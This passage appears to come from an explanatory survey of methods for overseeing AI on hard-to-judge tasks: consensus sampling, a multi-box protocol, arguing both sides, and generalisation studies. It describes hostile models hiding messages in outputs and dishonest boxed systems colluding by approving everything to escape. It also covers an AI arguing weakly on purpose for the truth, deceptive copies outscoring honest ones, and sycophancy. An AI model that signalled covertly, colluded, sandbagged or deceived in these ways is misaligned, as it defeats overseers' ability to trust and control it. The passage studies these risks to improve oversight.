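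It is less clear that the method worked for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, which the theory does not explain. A related reward rule with stronger guarantees of honesty for small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Three of four other models changed little on the same test. The fourth improved, but the researchers had used the right answers to choose which version of it to keep.

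The responses all came from one model, so the rule could at best recover what that model believed. If the model has learned a false belief, it can honestly give the same wrong answer in all 64 samples.

### Releasing only what several models would write

Consensus sampling also uses agreement, but it requires several different models and does not depend on their incentives. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. The method needs to know how likely each model is to produce any given output, which language models can calculate. It then works as follows:

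1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each model assigns to this output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*. Release the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the output is not released, start again. After *R* failed attempts, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The third produces a particular output containing a hidden encryption key half the time, while each safe model produces it one time in a million. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million, and the average of all three is about one in six. The method therefore samples this output in about one attempt in six but releases only about six in a million of those samples. The chance of releasing it on any given attempt is about one in a million, the same as the chance that a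 safe model produces it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. The bound holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe". The unsafe models can convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits through each answer, or 2 bits when *R* is 3. This limits the message a system can send by choosing among correct answers, though the bits can add up over many questions.

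A hostile model can also make the method give no answer more often by assigning low probabilities to good outputs. How often this happens depends on the safe models' overlap, the extent to which they assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. Reducing it below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

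Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a 67-bit number in every image. Picking a source at random would release such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials and always gave an answer when allowed up to four attempts. This was an easy case, because the two safe sources were the same model and therefore overlapped completely.

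Separately trained language models may overlap very little in the text they produce, since two models can express the same idea in countless ways, and the overlap may shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. Consensus sampling is therefore better suited to short answers, such as yes or no, but for these it depends more heavily on the safe models being right. If two safe models both wrongly classify a program as easy to maintain, the method will usually pass on the mistake.

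*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After *R* failed attempts, it releases one of the rejected outputs. This adds to the bound the probability that all attempts fail, multiplied by the risk of the output it then releases. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts all fail 99% of the time, so nearly every answer is a rejected output. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the models disagree most, which is when the original method would give no answer.

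### Can isolated systems agree only on the truth?

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes having superintelligent systems judge one another without human involvement. The systems differ greatly from one another, and each is isolated in its own "box". They submit proofs that they are aligned with human values and assess one another's proofs, but they cannot see one another's assessments. A system gains reputation when its assessments are correct. It can leave its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

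Because no person checks the assessments, the protocol decides which are correct by finding the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another and treating the majority view in that group as the truth. Negozio compares this to a teacher whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The teacher separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, but liars who forgot to settle this detail probably won't.

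The proof that agreement rates can identify the honest systems assumes that any pair with at least one dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. Two honest systems that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With ten systems and 1,000 assessments, the difference between 82% and 50% makes the chance of failing to identify the honest group less than one in five million.

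But dishonest systems can agree much more than half the time without communicating. Suppose six of the ten systems approve every proof and the other four are honest. The six always agree with one another and form the largest group, so the protocol treats their approvals as correct. They don't need to coordinate, because Negozio assumes that every system wants to be released, and approving everything is an obvious way to get released. Christiano's search among copies failed for a similar reason.

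Honest systems can also share mistakes. Suppose five systems each answer 80% of questions correctly. A majority vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. If a common misconception reduces each system's accuracy to 20% on some questions, a majority vote on those questions is right only 6% of the time, even if the systems' errors are otherwise independent.

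Evidence suggests that shared errors are a problem for current models. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models, including ones from different developers. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, deceptive copies could outscore honest ones without communicating.

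None of these studies tested superintelligent systems designed to be very different from one another. Negozio requires such differences but does not explain how to create them. Even if designers could, the systems might still learn the same mistakes from the same human writings.

### Arguing for opposite conclusions

If agreement can mislead, people might instead test how easily an AI could mislead them. In the forum post *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Barstad proposes asking an AI to argue for a claim and then for its opposite. If the AI can make both arguments convincing, people cannot trust the method they used to judge them.

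In the full proposal, the AI breaks each argument into small steps that reviewers can judge separately, without knowing the overall conclusion. A program predicts how reviewers would judge each step, and a scoring rule combines these predictions into a score for the whole argument. Suppose the argument that a payments program is easy to maintain scores 92 out of 100. The scoring rule fails the test if the argument that the program is hard to maintain scores 90, but passes if that argument scores only 35.

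This test can show that a scoring rule is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. A rule that gives a high score to every argument for "easy to maintain" and a low score to all others would also pass. Barstad would therefore restrict the scoring rules an AI can propose, for example by requiring short code and hiding the argument's topic from the rule. Other AIs would then look for two permitted rules that give high scores to opposite conclusions. If they find a pair, the restrictions are too loose.

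The test also depends on the AI trying equally hard on both sides. A hostile system could argue well for the false claim and deliberately argue badly for the true one, making the false claim appear trustworthy. Barstad leaves open how to prevent this. Users could reward different systems for finding the best argument on each side, as in debate, but the systems might still gain more by cooperating with each other.

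Barstad reports no experiments, and the proposal needs a program that accurately predicts human judgments. After debates run by Carro and colleagues, many people still chose the false statement, which suggests that scoring rules based on human judgment would often fail the test. Barstad also thinks that scoring rules may pass only in fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science, which would exclude many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

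### Hoping that good behaviour carries over

People can also train an AI on tasks they can check and hope that it behaves equally well on tasks they cannot. Researchers call this generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody knows how to score such designs reliably, but people can train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, whose results are known. An AI that learns to predict them well may come to understand what makes models honest.

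An AI that learns to predict test results may also learn only what those tests measure. If a dishonest model can pass the tests, the AI can predict every result correctly and still have learned little about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already write well, and that some people take progress on checkable tasks as a sign that skill will spread to fuzzy ones. But people can judge much writing reliably, so developers can train models directly to write well. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that skill will spread to tasks people judge badly.

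Mytsyk and colleagues' results show that learned behaviour can fail to carry over even to a very similar task. They compared several ways of reducing sycophancy, using one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that also asked for a prediction of how others would answer. One method, pinpoint tuning, changes only the parts of a model that seem responsible for sycophancy. The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points, when the user had stated an opinion.

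| Method | Prompt used in training | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | +20 | +13 |
| Training on artificial examples with known answers | +22 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | +19 | −12 |

All three methods looked similarly successful on the training prompt. Only testing with the other prompt showed that pinpoint tuning had made the model less accurate on it. The researchers could measure this because they knew the right answers to all 100 test questions. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, a similar failure could go unnoticed.

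A common measure of generalisation has the same limitation, because calculating it requires the correct answers. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the imperfect answers of weaker ones, and measured how much of the gap in performance the strong models recovered. For example, a weak model might be right 60% of the time. If a strong model is right 70% of the time when trained on the weak model's answers and 80% when trained on correct answers, it has recovered half the gap.

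Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying generalisation on substitutes for the real task. One is a question that experts can answer but non-experts judge badly, so non-experts can supervise the AI and experts can measure the result. Another is a research project that finished after the AI's training data ends, so researchers know the outcome but the AI has not seen it. Such tests could show which kinds of training generalise most reliably, but researchers would still have to judge whether the substitutes resemble the real task.
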